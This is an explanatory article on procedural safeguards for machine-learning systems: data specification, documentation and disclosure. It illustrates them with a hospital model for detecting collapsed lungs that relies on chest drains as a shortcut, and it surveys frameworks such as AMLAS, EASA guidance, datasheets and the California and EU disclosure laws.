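# Procedural safeguards for machine-learning systems: safety audits, staff training and specification of training sets

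## What procedural safeguards are

Procedural safeguards are safety measures that people carry out around a system, rather than measures engineers build into it. Factory inspections, safety courses for crane operators and warning signs are examples. A machine-learning system is software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The three main procedural safeguards for such a system are specifying and documenting the data it learns from, training the staff who build and use it, and auditing both the system and the organisation behind it.

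The term "procedural safeguards" comes from safety engineering. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) listed 24 principles from the field's literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applied these categories to machine learning, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016, revised 2017) extended that work with worked cases. Measures in the first three categories are part of a system's design, so they work without anyone remembering to apply them. A procedural safeguard works only if people carry it out properly, so an organisation can have one in its written procedures without benefiting from it.

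### Risk, uncertainty and safety

The obvious definition of safety is low risk. In its standard technical sense, risk is an expected value, calculated by multiplying the severity of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if analysts measure the severity of a possible accident in deaths, its risk is the statistically expected number of deaths. Engineers often don't know the probabilities this calculation requires. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, contrasts a roulette table, where the odds are known, with a choice between two dinner parties, where there are no odds to know. The first is a decision under risk and the second is a decision under uncertainty. Uncertainty also includes the worse case in which people cannot even list the possible outcomes.

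Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that someone could in principle obtain, though it may be out of reach in practice. In the thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006), Möller argues that common engineering practice is hard to explain if safety means only reducing risk, and that an adequate concept of safety must also include reducing uncertainty.

Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars per life saved, money that could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson argues that the engineer should still include lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and it is hard to account for that possibility within the calculation itself. Some decision theorists reply that probabilities can capture all uncertainty, including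 this kind. That may be true in theory, but the engineer has to decide about lifeboats for a new kind of ship, for which nobody has failure statistics.

Varshney and Alemzadeh take their definition of safety from this line of work. They define it as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty associated with harmful outcomes. They count an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold, so a wrong medical diagnosis can be a safety problem but a badly chosen advertisement is not.

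### The four categories in engineering

Inherently safe design removes a hazard from the system instead of controlling it. In the stock example, filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen removes the danger of a hydrogen fire, while keeping the hydrogen and adding equipment to prevent ignition only controls it. Hansson recommends removal as the first step.

A safety reserve is the margin between what a structure must withstand and what it can withstand. With a safety factor of 2, engineers design a bridge to bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. Part of that reserve covers uncertainties with known statistics, such as variation in the strength of steel, and another part covers mistakes in the theory or the design, for which no statistics exist.

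A safe-fail system stays safe when it fails. The classic example is the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep and lets go.

Procedural safeguards make up the fourth category. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* does not use the term, but it describes several practices of this kind. One is regular inspection, because many severe accidents have come from poor maintenance of equipment that was in excellent shape when new. Another is educating operators. A third is incident reporting, preferably with an anonymous channel so that people will admit their mistakes. All of these practices depend on managers who give safety priority. Hansson adds that inspectors need a mandate as well as competence, and that educated operators need the authority to halt a process they consider acutely dangerous.

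Procedural safeguards are particularly useful against uncertainty. A designer can protect only against failures they have thought of, plus any others that a general safety reserve happens to cover, while an inspector or operator may notice a failure that nobody foresaw. People are also a source of uncertainty. Hansson cites evidence that drivers whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later. No engineer could have assigned a meaningful probability to that reaction beforehand.

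### Why the choice of data is a safety decision

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as an X-ray image, and returns a prediction, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Developers fit it to a training set, a collection of inputs for which somebody has already recorded the right answer, or label. This fitting is model training, and it has nothing to do with staff training, which means teaching people. A prediction error is a mismatch between the model's prediction and the label. Developers measure average error with the formula

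$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

in which *h* is the model, *m* the number of examples, *x<sub>i</sub>* an input and *y<sub>i</sub>* its label. The loss *L* is a number for how far the prediction lies from the label. In the simplest case *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the formula gives the share of examples that the model gets wrong. Model training looks for an *h* that makes this average small on the training set. Developers then compute the same average on a test set, made up of examples that they kept out of model training, to estimate how the model will do on new cases.

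The estimate holds only if the test examples resemble the cases the model will be used on. Varshney's main criticism of standard practice is that it assumes this resemblance, which may be absent in ways that nobody can check afterwards. Even a representative training set may contain hardly any examples of some rare kinds of case, and the model's output on those depends on the mathematical form the developers chose for it and hardly at all on evidence. If a hospital uses the model on only a handful of patients, the error on those few can also be much larger than the estimated average. The loss is usually an abstract quantity, which may count a missed collapsed lung and a false alarm as one error each.

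Engineers can write down what ordinary software must do and check the program against that document. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a formal specification of this kind is generally not feasible for machine-learning models, which learn their task from the training data. A common substitute is to specify the data. The choice of training examples largely determines what the system will do, and a written data specification lets others examine that choice.

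Varshney and Alemzadeh give an example from their employer, IBM, which wanted to predict which employees would resign within six months. Some of the strongest patterns in the historical data came from people who had joined when IBM bought their company, and whose contracts obliged them to stay for a fixed period. These patterns were real but useless for predicting future resignations, because the contract terms would not keep applying. The team had insisted on a model made of readable rules, which let it catch a problem that a good score on the historical data would have hidden.

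### The four categories in machine learning

Varshney intends the four categories for applications such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where errors do serious harm and developers are often unsure whether the training data represent the people about whom the model will make predictions. Minimising average error is enough when choosing how far to compress a video stream, because the stakes are low and huge amounts of data are available for testing.

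Inherently safe design becomes a preference for models that people can read, as in the IBM case, and the exclusion of inputs that have no causal connection with the outcome. Either may cost some accuracy on the usual measures. For safety reserves, developers look for a model that holds up under the worst plausible conditions. If *θ* stands for whatever is unknown, such as the true share of sick patients, they minimise

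$$\max_{\theta}\,\bigl(R(h,\theta) - R^{*}(\theta)\bigr)$$

where *R*(*h*, *θ*) is the expected error of the chosen model under condition *θ*, and *R*\*(*θ*) is the error of the best model that they could have built had they known *θ*. The difference is the price of not knowing, and the method keeps the largest such price as small as it can.

In machine learning, safe fail takes the form of the reject option. The model makes no prediction when its confidence is low, and typically a person examines the case instead. A model's confidence means little for inputs unlike anything in its training set, so Varshney and Alemzadeh would always send cases with rare combinations of features to a person.

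Varshney's paper and the later version with Alemzadeh define procedural safeguards as whatever people add outside a system's basic working design, such as "audits, training, posted warnings". Neither paper spends more than three short paragraphs on the subject. Both leave audits and staff training aside as practices that carry over from other fields, and add two ideas specific to machine learning. The first is interface design. Defining a training set or setting up an evaluation involves subtleties that can cause harm later, so the software should guide and warn its operators, who are often not specialists. The second is openness. Public source code lets outsiders look for hazards, but a model's behaviour depends on data as much as on code, so the data should be open too.

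The first of these ideas fits poorly in the procedural category. A screen that warns a developer when the test set overlaps the training set works whether or not anyone remembers to check. By the test of who has to remember, it is a designed-in safeguard, and only deciding what it should warn about is procedural. Openness fits better, since published data protect people only if someone examines them. So does testing surgical robots in simulated emergencies, which Varshney and Alemzadeh also class as procedural, because people must plan and run the tests. The reject option is hard to classify too, because it is part of the software but normally relies on a competent person being there to take the case.

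Later writers kept the emphasis on interfaces. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) applies the four categories to self-driving cars and gives procedural safeguards one paragraph near the end, mostly about displays that would show the driver how uncertain the model is. In current usage, the word "safeguard" no longer distinguishes procedures from measures built into the design. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, applies it to any technical measure or process meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm. The distinction is still worth keeping because a designed-in measure fails when the design is wrong, while even a well-conceived procedure can fail because the person responsible was busy or never had the authority to act.

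Safety engineers distinguish nominal safety, in which every element of a design meets the regulations and criteria, from substantive safety, which is how the system actually performs over the long term. Varshney raises this distinction in the closing pages but leaves it for future work. A signed audit report or a full attendance list from a training course is evidence of nominal safety.

### A hospital that looks for collapsed lungs

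In this invented example, a hospital uses a model to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It X-rays 20,000 patients a year, once each, and 400 of them (2%) have a collapsed lung, a condition in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Half of the 400 already have a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The model detects 95% of the cases with a drain and 70% of those without one, so each year it misses 10 cases with a drain and 60 without. A radiologist reads every image afterwards.

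The pattern comes from a real finding. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. They scored it by the area under the curve, the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.87 on collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 on cases treated with a drain and only 0.77 on cases without one. It was weakest on the patients who most needed it, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients. Drains are common in images of the condition and easy to see, so a model can score well by relying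 on them.

The size of the gap varies a good deal between models. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a newer model on the same public collection and measured 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They still found signs that the model relied on drains, and they cite earlier work that found the same pattern in a second collection and in several other models. However, some of the drain labels in their comparison are unreliable. Software had recorded whether a drain was present in images without a collapsed lung, and when the team checked five images by eye, three marked as drain-free had a drain.

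The other invented figures are realistic in size. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* tested a commercial chest X-ray tool on patients of whom 2.0% had a collapsed lung. The tool detected 70% of those cases at the lowest threshold listed, and the radiologists' written reports also identified 70%. A radiologist who reads every image after the model is also a procedural safeguard, but one that can miss cases.

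## Specifying the training set before collecting data

The hospital's model misses 30% of collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. A weakness like this is easiest to prevent before anyone gathers the images. A data specification is a document, written at that stage, that states what the training and test data must contain and how someone will check this.

One published method for writing a specification is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), divides the work into six stages, the third of which deals with data. In that stage, the developers write data requirements, a report justifying them, and a log of the decisions they take while collecting and preparing the data. They also produce three separate data sets and record how well each meets the requirements. In the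 justification report, they must argue that data meeting the requirements make it possible to train a model that meets its safety requirements. They cannot claim more than that, because data alone do not guarantee a safe model.

AMLAS produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence over the six stages. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, considered how the method would work in healthcare. NHS Digital, which then ran information technology for England's health service, issued a medical supplement to it.

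### Operating conditions and hazards

The specification starts with the operating conditions, which are the people, places, equipment and circumstances the system has to handle. For the hospital, these might be adult patients, front-view chest X-rays, the types of X-ray machine it owns, patients with and without drains, and a radiologist who reads every image after the model has processed it. They also include clinical practice. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict which COVID-19 patients will die in intensive care. The models' results depend heavily on which patients a hospital admits to intensive care, and this changes with the number of free beds.

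Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the link between operating conditions and safe behaviour as a contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

For every input *i* in the set *I* of possible inputs, if *i* satisfies the assumptions *A*, which are the operating conditions, then the model's output *M*(*i*) must satisfy the guarantee *G*. An X-ray of a child falls outside the operating conditions, so the guarantee does not cover it, and the hospital needs another way to keep children's images away from the model.

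Nobody can prove such a statement for every possible image. Burton's fallback is a minimum probability that the guarantee holds. That probability depends on how often each kind of case turns up, which developers of complex systems never know exactly. The hospital's figures show how much the mix matters. Half of its collapsed lungs have a drain, so overall sensitivity is

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 70\% = 82.5\%$$

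In the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains. On a set with that mix, the hospital's model would score 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% without having improved. Neither total shows the 70% score on collapsed lungs without a drain, so the guarantee has to set a separate minimum for them.

The next step is to list the hazards. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* gives several techniques for this, including structured sessions built on questions that begin "what if" or "how could". NHS Digital wants clinicians to take part, because engineers and safety staff alone are unlikely to identify the right hazards in time.

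At the hospital, somebody might ask what happens if the patient is lying down, since the air then collects at the front of the chest, where it is hard to see. Others might ask whether the model could be detecting drains instead of the air, or whether radiologists will grow careless when the model flags nothing. No training set can fix that last hazard, so the people who plan staff training take it on.

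### Turning hazards into data requirements

AMLAS has four kinds of data requirement. Relevance is how closely the data match the operating conditions, and completeness is whether they cover the full range of those conditions. Balance concerns how many examples there are of each kind. Accuracy covers the measurements and the labels. Part of the hospital's specification could look like this:

| Kind | Hazard | Requirement | Acceptance check |
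|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Other machines process images differently | Every image comes from a type of machine the hospital uses | Read the machine type stored with each image |
| Completeness | Air is harder to see when the patient is lying down | Upright and lying-down images, both with and without a collapsed lung | Count each combination and list the empty ones |
| Balance | The model looks for drains instead of air | 300 collapsed lungs without a drain in the test data, and images with a drain but no collapsed lung | Count all four combinations of drain and collapsed lung |
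| Accuracy | Labels copied from written reports repeat the reports' mistakes | Two radiologists label each image and settle disagreements by discussion | A third radiologist relabels a random sample |

The number of combinations a complete training set must cover grows quickly with each added condition. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and one more condition with ten settings would make 168,560. They accept that most practical systems will have gaps in coverage, but the developers have to find the gaps and explain why each one is tolerable.

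It is easy to check a data set for the wrong kind of balance. A data set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients can still be unbalanced in another important respect, such as sex. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that had impressive reported accuracy, but 93.6% of its training data came from men. A requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed this before model training began.

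Developers can also meet a requirement by changing what they count. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the specification requires equal numbers of every road sign in the highway code. The data contain too few of the signs that warn of particular animals, so the developers merge those signs into a single class to balance the set. The model can then no longer tell these signs apart. The merger may well be harmless, because a driver would slow down for any of them, but it changes what the system does, so someone who understands the hazards should approve it.

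### Defining the label

A requirement for accurate labels is of little use until someone has defined the label. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe this problem in IBM's model for predicting resignations over the next six months. The obvious way to build the training set, labeling past resigners as leavers and everyone still employed as stayers, would mislabel current employees who were about to resign. The model would learn the wrong label for the kind of people it was supposed to detect, and collecting more data in the same way would add more of these errors.

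A sounder definition starts from a date at least six months in the past, so that the company already knows who resigned in the six months that followed. The set includes everyone employed on that date, with only the information the company held at the time. Those who resigned within the six months count as leavers.

A collapsed lung looks easier to define, but its labels in public data sets have had problems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the labels in collections such as ChestX-ray14 came from radiology reports and that nobody verified them image by image. Some images taken after treatment are still labelled positive. The specification has to state whether "collapsed lung" means that the patient has the diagnosis or that air is visible in the image. The second definition is more useful for a tool that flags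 images.

The labelling procedure matters as well as the labellers' qualifications. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same three specialists produced labels in two ways, by majority vote and by discussing cases until they agreed. Switching to the discussed labels cut the model's errors by 30%. Poor labels can also make a model less accurate on one subgroup in particular. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", and found that labellers had marked just 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease as "abnormal". A model trained on those labels had an area under the curve of 0.76 for that disease, compared with 0.91 overall, though the disease is also hard to see.

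In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects developers to write and review labelling rules and to set quality requirements for any outside firm that does the labelling. The hospital's rules should also prevent the radiologists from seeing the model's predictions while they label, or their labels will drift towards those predictions.

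### Collection period, exclusions and test data

The collection period needs a start date and an end date, each with a reason. Data from a few summer months would miss the crowded winter wards, while ten years of data would include machines that the hospital has since scrapped. NHS Digital warns manufacturers not to assume that historic data is free of bias just because it comes from the hospital where they will install the model. Changes in staff, equipment, procedures and patients all affect the data.

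Exclusions need the same care. Many blurred images, for example, come from patients who cannot keep still or hold their breath, and these tend to be the sickest patients. The training set should include such images if the model will be used on them, and if the specification excludes them, the operating conditions must too.

Hawkins and colleagues require three data sets. Developers build the model with the first and test candidate versions on the second. The third, the verification data, stays hidden from them until they consider a model ready for release. A separate team collects it to try to break the model. The secrecy is necessary because developers who know about a particular failure can adjust the model to get that example right while it still fails on similar ones.

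EASA similarly requires that test data for safety-related systems share no data point with the training data. This rule is too weak for medical images. The public collection in the chest-drain study holds 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, so a random split by image would put many patients in both the training and test sets, and the model could score well partly by recognising them. The hospital should split by patient. Although it X-rays each patient only once a year, a collection that spans more than a year can include the same person twice.

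### Finding enough untreated patients

The hospital's specification calls for 300 collapsed lungs without a drain in the test data, so that chance does not swamp the measured sensitivity. The hospital sees 200 such cases among 20,000 X-rays a year, or 1%. Finding 300 of them by ordinary collection would therefore take about

$$\frac{300}{0.01} = 30{,}000 \text{ X-rays}$$

which is a year and a half of the hospital's entire output. Those cases are for testing alone, and model training needs its own. A specification that asks only for a large and representative sample will not produce them on any reasonable schedule, so it has to order targeted collection.

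Searching the archive for reports that mention a collapsed lung but no drain is quick, but it finds only the cases that radiologists noticed at the time. The cases they missed are probably the hardest, so a test set without them would overstate the model's accuracy. A specialist should therefore also reread a random sample of images whose reports do not mention a collapsed lung.

The other way is to bring in more hospitals. Three of the same size would produce 30,000 X-rays in six months. However, the model could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the collapsed lung. If most of the undrained collapsed lungs come from one hospital and most of the healthy lungs from another, any difference between their X-ray machines becomes a clue to the diagnosis. Each hospital should therefore supply X-rays of collapsed and healthy lungs, both with and without a drain.

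Targeted collection deliberately distorts the mix of cases, so the overall score on such a set doesn't measure the model's performance in practice until someone reweights the subgroups to their real shares. The hospital also needs an untargeted sample to estimate how many false alarms the model will raise in a normal week.

Recording whether a drain is present takes almost no effort during labelling but a great deal later. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports experiments on CheXpert, a public collection without drain labels. To build test sets balanced across the four combinations, the researchers first trained a second model to detect drains, using labels that another group had made for part of the collection. That model had an area under the curve of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images. The researchers then discarded every image for which its prediction was uncertain.

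### Acceptance checks and later changes

The team should choose its acceptance checks before it sees the data because, according to EASA, people who choose a check afterwards are liable to pick one that justifies the data they already have. For simple quantities such as a patient's age or the brightness of an image, standard statistical tests can compare the data with the operating conditions. Whole images are harder to check because nobody can list every possible background. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* concludes that checking completeness takes several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement. It includes a grid for choosing among the methods.

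When the data fall short, AMLAS lets developers go ahead if they record a justification. This is realistic because some data, such as film of a child running in front of a fast car, are too dangerous or expensive to collect. It is also the weakest point of the method, because developers can meet the requirement with a poor justification, and only a reviewer who knows the subject can tell it from a good one. NHS Digital recommends that clinicians take part in this step.

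Once the team has accepted the data, it should put the data and the specification under version control, keeping every numbered version with a note of who changed what and why. EASA expects developers to be able to trace each data set to its sources and repeat every operation they performed on it. Once the data are finished, the team writes a separate record of what they contain.

Version control matters most after a failed test. The natural response is to add training images of the kind the model got wrong and test again. By then the developers know what is in the test set, and EASA warns that they may need a new, independent one. The hospital could then have to find another 300 undrained cases, so collecting extra cases the first time is worthwhile.

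### Standards and the EU AI Act

AMLAS and EASA's concept paper agree on most points, but their requirements for the mix of cases can conflict. EASA's paper calls for representative data, with cases in the proportions that occur in use, while AMLAS calls for balanced data, which usually includes a higher proportion of rare cases. A representative set of 20,000 of the hospital's X-rays has 200 undrained cases, and a balanced set of the same size has far more. The hospital needs both, so its specification should state which data set serves which purpose.

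EASA's texts are still changing. EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It would extend the paper to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to systems that operate with no person present. EASA is developing binding rules separately. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published its first proposal in November 2025, closed the comment period in March 2026 and had not responded to the comments by September. For the first step, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a process for writing down operating conditions in a form that fits EASA's framework, and tries it on a collision-avoidance system.

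ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, defines a separate life cycle for the data set, from requirements to maintenance, and includes a safety analysis of the possible effects of faults in the data. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which covers machine learning in any industry, defines ways to measure data quality, including completeness and balance. A developer can use these measures, but the levels required depend on the hazards of the particular system.

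In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act makes much of this practice a legal duty for high-risk systems. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must also address the data's origin, labelling and any gaps, and the assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Addressing those assumptions would have exposed the problem with the resignation model's labels. Article 10 also requires providers to examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, a requirement that EASA sets beside its own objectives.

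These duties do not apply yet. Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed uses, which include recruitment and decisions about promotion or dismissal. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. That later date would probably apply to the hospital's model, which is a medical device. The regulation also lets providers and users of any AI system process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could do so. A hospital checking its model's performance by ethnic group may find this useful well before 2028.

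### Subgroups that nobody thought of

A specification cannot include a subgroup that its writers have not thought of. The public chest X-ray collection had labels for 14 conditions but none for drains. A radiologist looking through a finished model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled the test images by drain only after this, and then measured the gap between the two groups. They also found that the model's positive predictions were right 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% for those without.

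Later work supports the explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested models on two public image collections and found that they assigned a higher probability of a collapsed lung to images with a drain. This held in both collections, for men and for women, and whether or not the lung had collapsed. How much this affects performance is less certain, since Pedersen and colleagues measured a much smaller gap in a newer model.

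Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to look for hidden subgroups, including reading through a model's errors. Another was to have a specialist list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test data, as a specification does. This worked well for hip fractures, where it showed that a model that detected 98.1% of fractures overall detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone. However, the method finds only the subgroups the specialist thinks of, and new treatments can make the list out of date.

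The last way is to let software group the images by how the model represents them internally, then look for groups with many errors. In the collapsed-lung images, 17% of the group with the most errors had a drain, compared with 84% of the group with the fewest. On the bone X-rays, the same technique separated almost nothing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a basic difficulty with this approach, which is that developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so the internal representation may have lost the feature that would separate the groups.

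A team does best to treat the first specification as a draft. It can collect a small batch, train a rough model, have a specialist review the errors and add what they find to the specification before collecting the full dataset. AMLAS allows for this. In one of its examples, developers find that the model fails more often on images taken in bright sunlight, and they may go back to collect more of them. It also makes sense to record easily recorded details, such as the ward, the machine and the patient's position, even when they don't relate to any listed hazard.

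### Collections too large to specify

Case-by-case specification does not work for the text that developers gather from the web to train large language models. Nobody can label trillions of words, and a general chatbot's operating conditions include almost anything a person might type. Paterson and colleagues note that AMLAS is mainly for conventional models such as image classifiers.

Developers write rules to filter the data. Typical rules keep certain languages, delete duplicates, drop pages that a small model rates as poor, and remove passages that overlap with test questions. Some developers also remove hazardous material. Every rule causes some errors. For example, a rule that deletes pages containing sexual words will also delete medical advice about breast cancer. Developers therefore read random samples of what each rule keeps and removes. They also train small models on differently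 filtered versions of the data and compare the results before training a large one. These checks are good at catching a rule that does widespread damage, but they can easily miss harm to a small subgroup.

The AMLAS requirements remain usable for test sets and for the smaller data sets that come later, such as the examples a developer uses to adapt a general model to one task. A hospital that buys a general-purpose model to read its X-rays cannot choose the original training data, but it can specify the 300 undrained cases on which to test the model before using it.

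## Documenting and disclosing the data that was used

Suppose the hospital finishes collecting its test data and has only 40 collapsed lungs without a drain, when the specification required 300. At this stage the team writes the data documentation, a record of what the data contain, where they came from and what people did to them. If the team records the shortfall, later users will know not to trust the measured sensitivity for undrained cases. The hospital can then collect the missing 260 cases or restrict its use of the model, since documenting the shortfall does not correct it.

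A specification guides the people who collect and check the data, while documentation is mostly for people who had no part in that work, such as a second hospital that wants to reuse the images.

### The questions in a datasheet

The best-known format is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions fall into seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a data set:

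| Group | What the questions cover | What the hospital might record |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the data set exists, who made it and who paid | To train and test a model that flags collapsed lungs |
| Composition | What each item is, how many there are, known errors, subgroups | Counts for all four combinations of drain and collapsed lung |
| Collection process | How, when and from whom the data came, and whether people consented | Dates, hospitals, types of X-ray machine |
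| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the makers changed or removed, and whether they kept the originals | Why some blurred images are missing, and how two radiologists settled disagreements |
| Uses | Past uses, possible uses and uses to avoid | Not for X-rays of children |
| Distribution | Who may have the data, and on what terms | Other hospitals, under contract |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors and what happens to old versions | A named person and a list of corrections |

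Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. An early version grouped the legal and ethical questions separately, and the product teams tended to avoid answering them, so the researchers moved them into the groups for each stage of the work. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

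Gebru and colleagues recommend reading every question in the datasheet before collecting any data. Someone who knows they will have to explain how they chose a sample may choose it more carefully, so a datasheet can have a little of the same effect as a specification. Gebru and colleagues do not want software to fill in the sheet, because much of the benefit comes from making people think about what they are doing.

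They acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a data set contains, and that nobody can foresee every use or misuse of the data. They also note that finding a bias often requires information that the makers do not have, such as patients' ethnicity. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) adds that the maintenance questions do not specifically address security. The hospital could therefore complete the whole sheet without recording who can alter the labels.

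A data card is a shorter and more structured record of the same kind. Google released an early one with Open Images, a public image collection, and Gebru and colleagues describe it as a lightweight datasheet. In the template from *Data Cards* (2022), the data set's makers choose a purpose from a short list, such as research or production, and add tags for the field. They enter suitable and unsuitable uses in separate boxes, including only those they know of, since nobody could list them all. Fixed boxes make two data sets easier to compare and probably suit busy teams better than open-ended questions, but they also make it easier to give brief, careless answers.

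### A useful answer and a useless one

One question about composition is whether the data set identifies any subgroups, how it does so, and how many cases each contains. For the hospital's test data, an answer that the set is diverse and covers adults of all ages and both sexes would be true and would answer part of the question, but readers could not use it.

A useful answer would state that radiologists recorded for every image whether a chest drain was present, and that the set has 300 collapsed lungs with a drain and 300 without. It would explain that the team found most of the cases without a drain by searching old reports, so cases that radiologists missed at the time are probably still too rare in the set. It would also state that nobody recorded ethnicity, and that readers should not quote an overall sensitivity from these data because the team chose the mix deliberately. Another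 hospital could use this information to decide whether the set suits its patients and what it would need to add.

Like a specification, a datasheet can include only what somebody has noticed. A datasheet for the public chest X-ray collection could not have stated how many images showed chest drains, because nobody had labelled them. But it could have described how software extracted the labels from written reports, which might have made an attentive reader suspicious.

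### How well people document their data

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data sets, offers a five-section template for dataset cards. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined all 24,065 data sets on the site as of March 2023. Only 7,433 (30.9%) had a card with any content, although these accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Another 6,578 had an empty card file.

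Among the 100 most downloaded data sets with a card, 86.0% had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Good cards may attract users, or popular data sets may come from organisations with more time to write cards. Most people who download data from the site get some documentation with it.

The cards mostly describe the data. In the 100 most downloaded cards, the section on what the data are took up 36.2% of the text, and the section on how they are arranged took up 33.6%. The section on considerations for use, which covers biases, social impact and other limitations, took up 2.1%. The hospital's warning about drains would go in this section, which averages 98 words when it is present.

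The 86.0% figure is generous because Yang and colleagues used software that looked for each section's title and checked whether there was text under it, so the useless answer about the hospital's data would have counted as complete. Completion rates also do not measure whether readers act on what they read. The researchers asked people to rate cards, and comprehensive content raised the ratings considerably, but this does not show that anyone chose better data as a result.

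The data sets behind the largest commercial models are usually not on a public site. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, cites the December 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large models on how much they disclose. The composition of training data was still among the subjects developers disclosed least about, particularly how they had acquired the data and what characteristics it had.

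### Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

Two laws now require some developers to publish an account of their training data. California's is Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, if the developer released them to the public in 2022 or later. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires a "high-level summary" on the developer's website with at least twelve items:

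- the sources or owners of the data sets
- how the data further the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, for which a general range will do
- the types of data point, or of label if there are labels
- whether any of the data are under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
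- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
- the period of collection, and whether it is continuing
- the dates on which the developer first used the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated

The law exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. It sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through existing unfair competition law.

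Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. This includes models that developers give away. Providers must use the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

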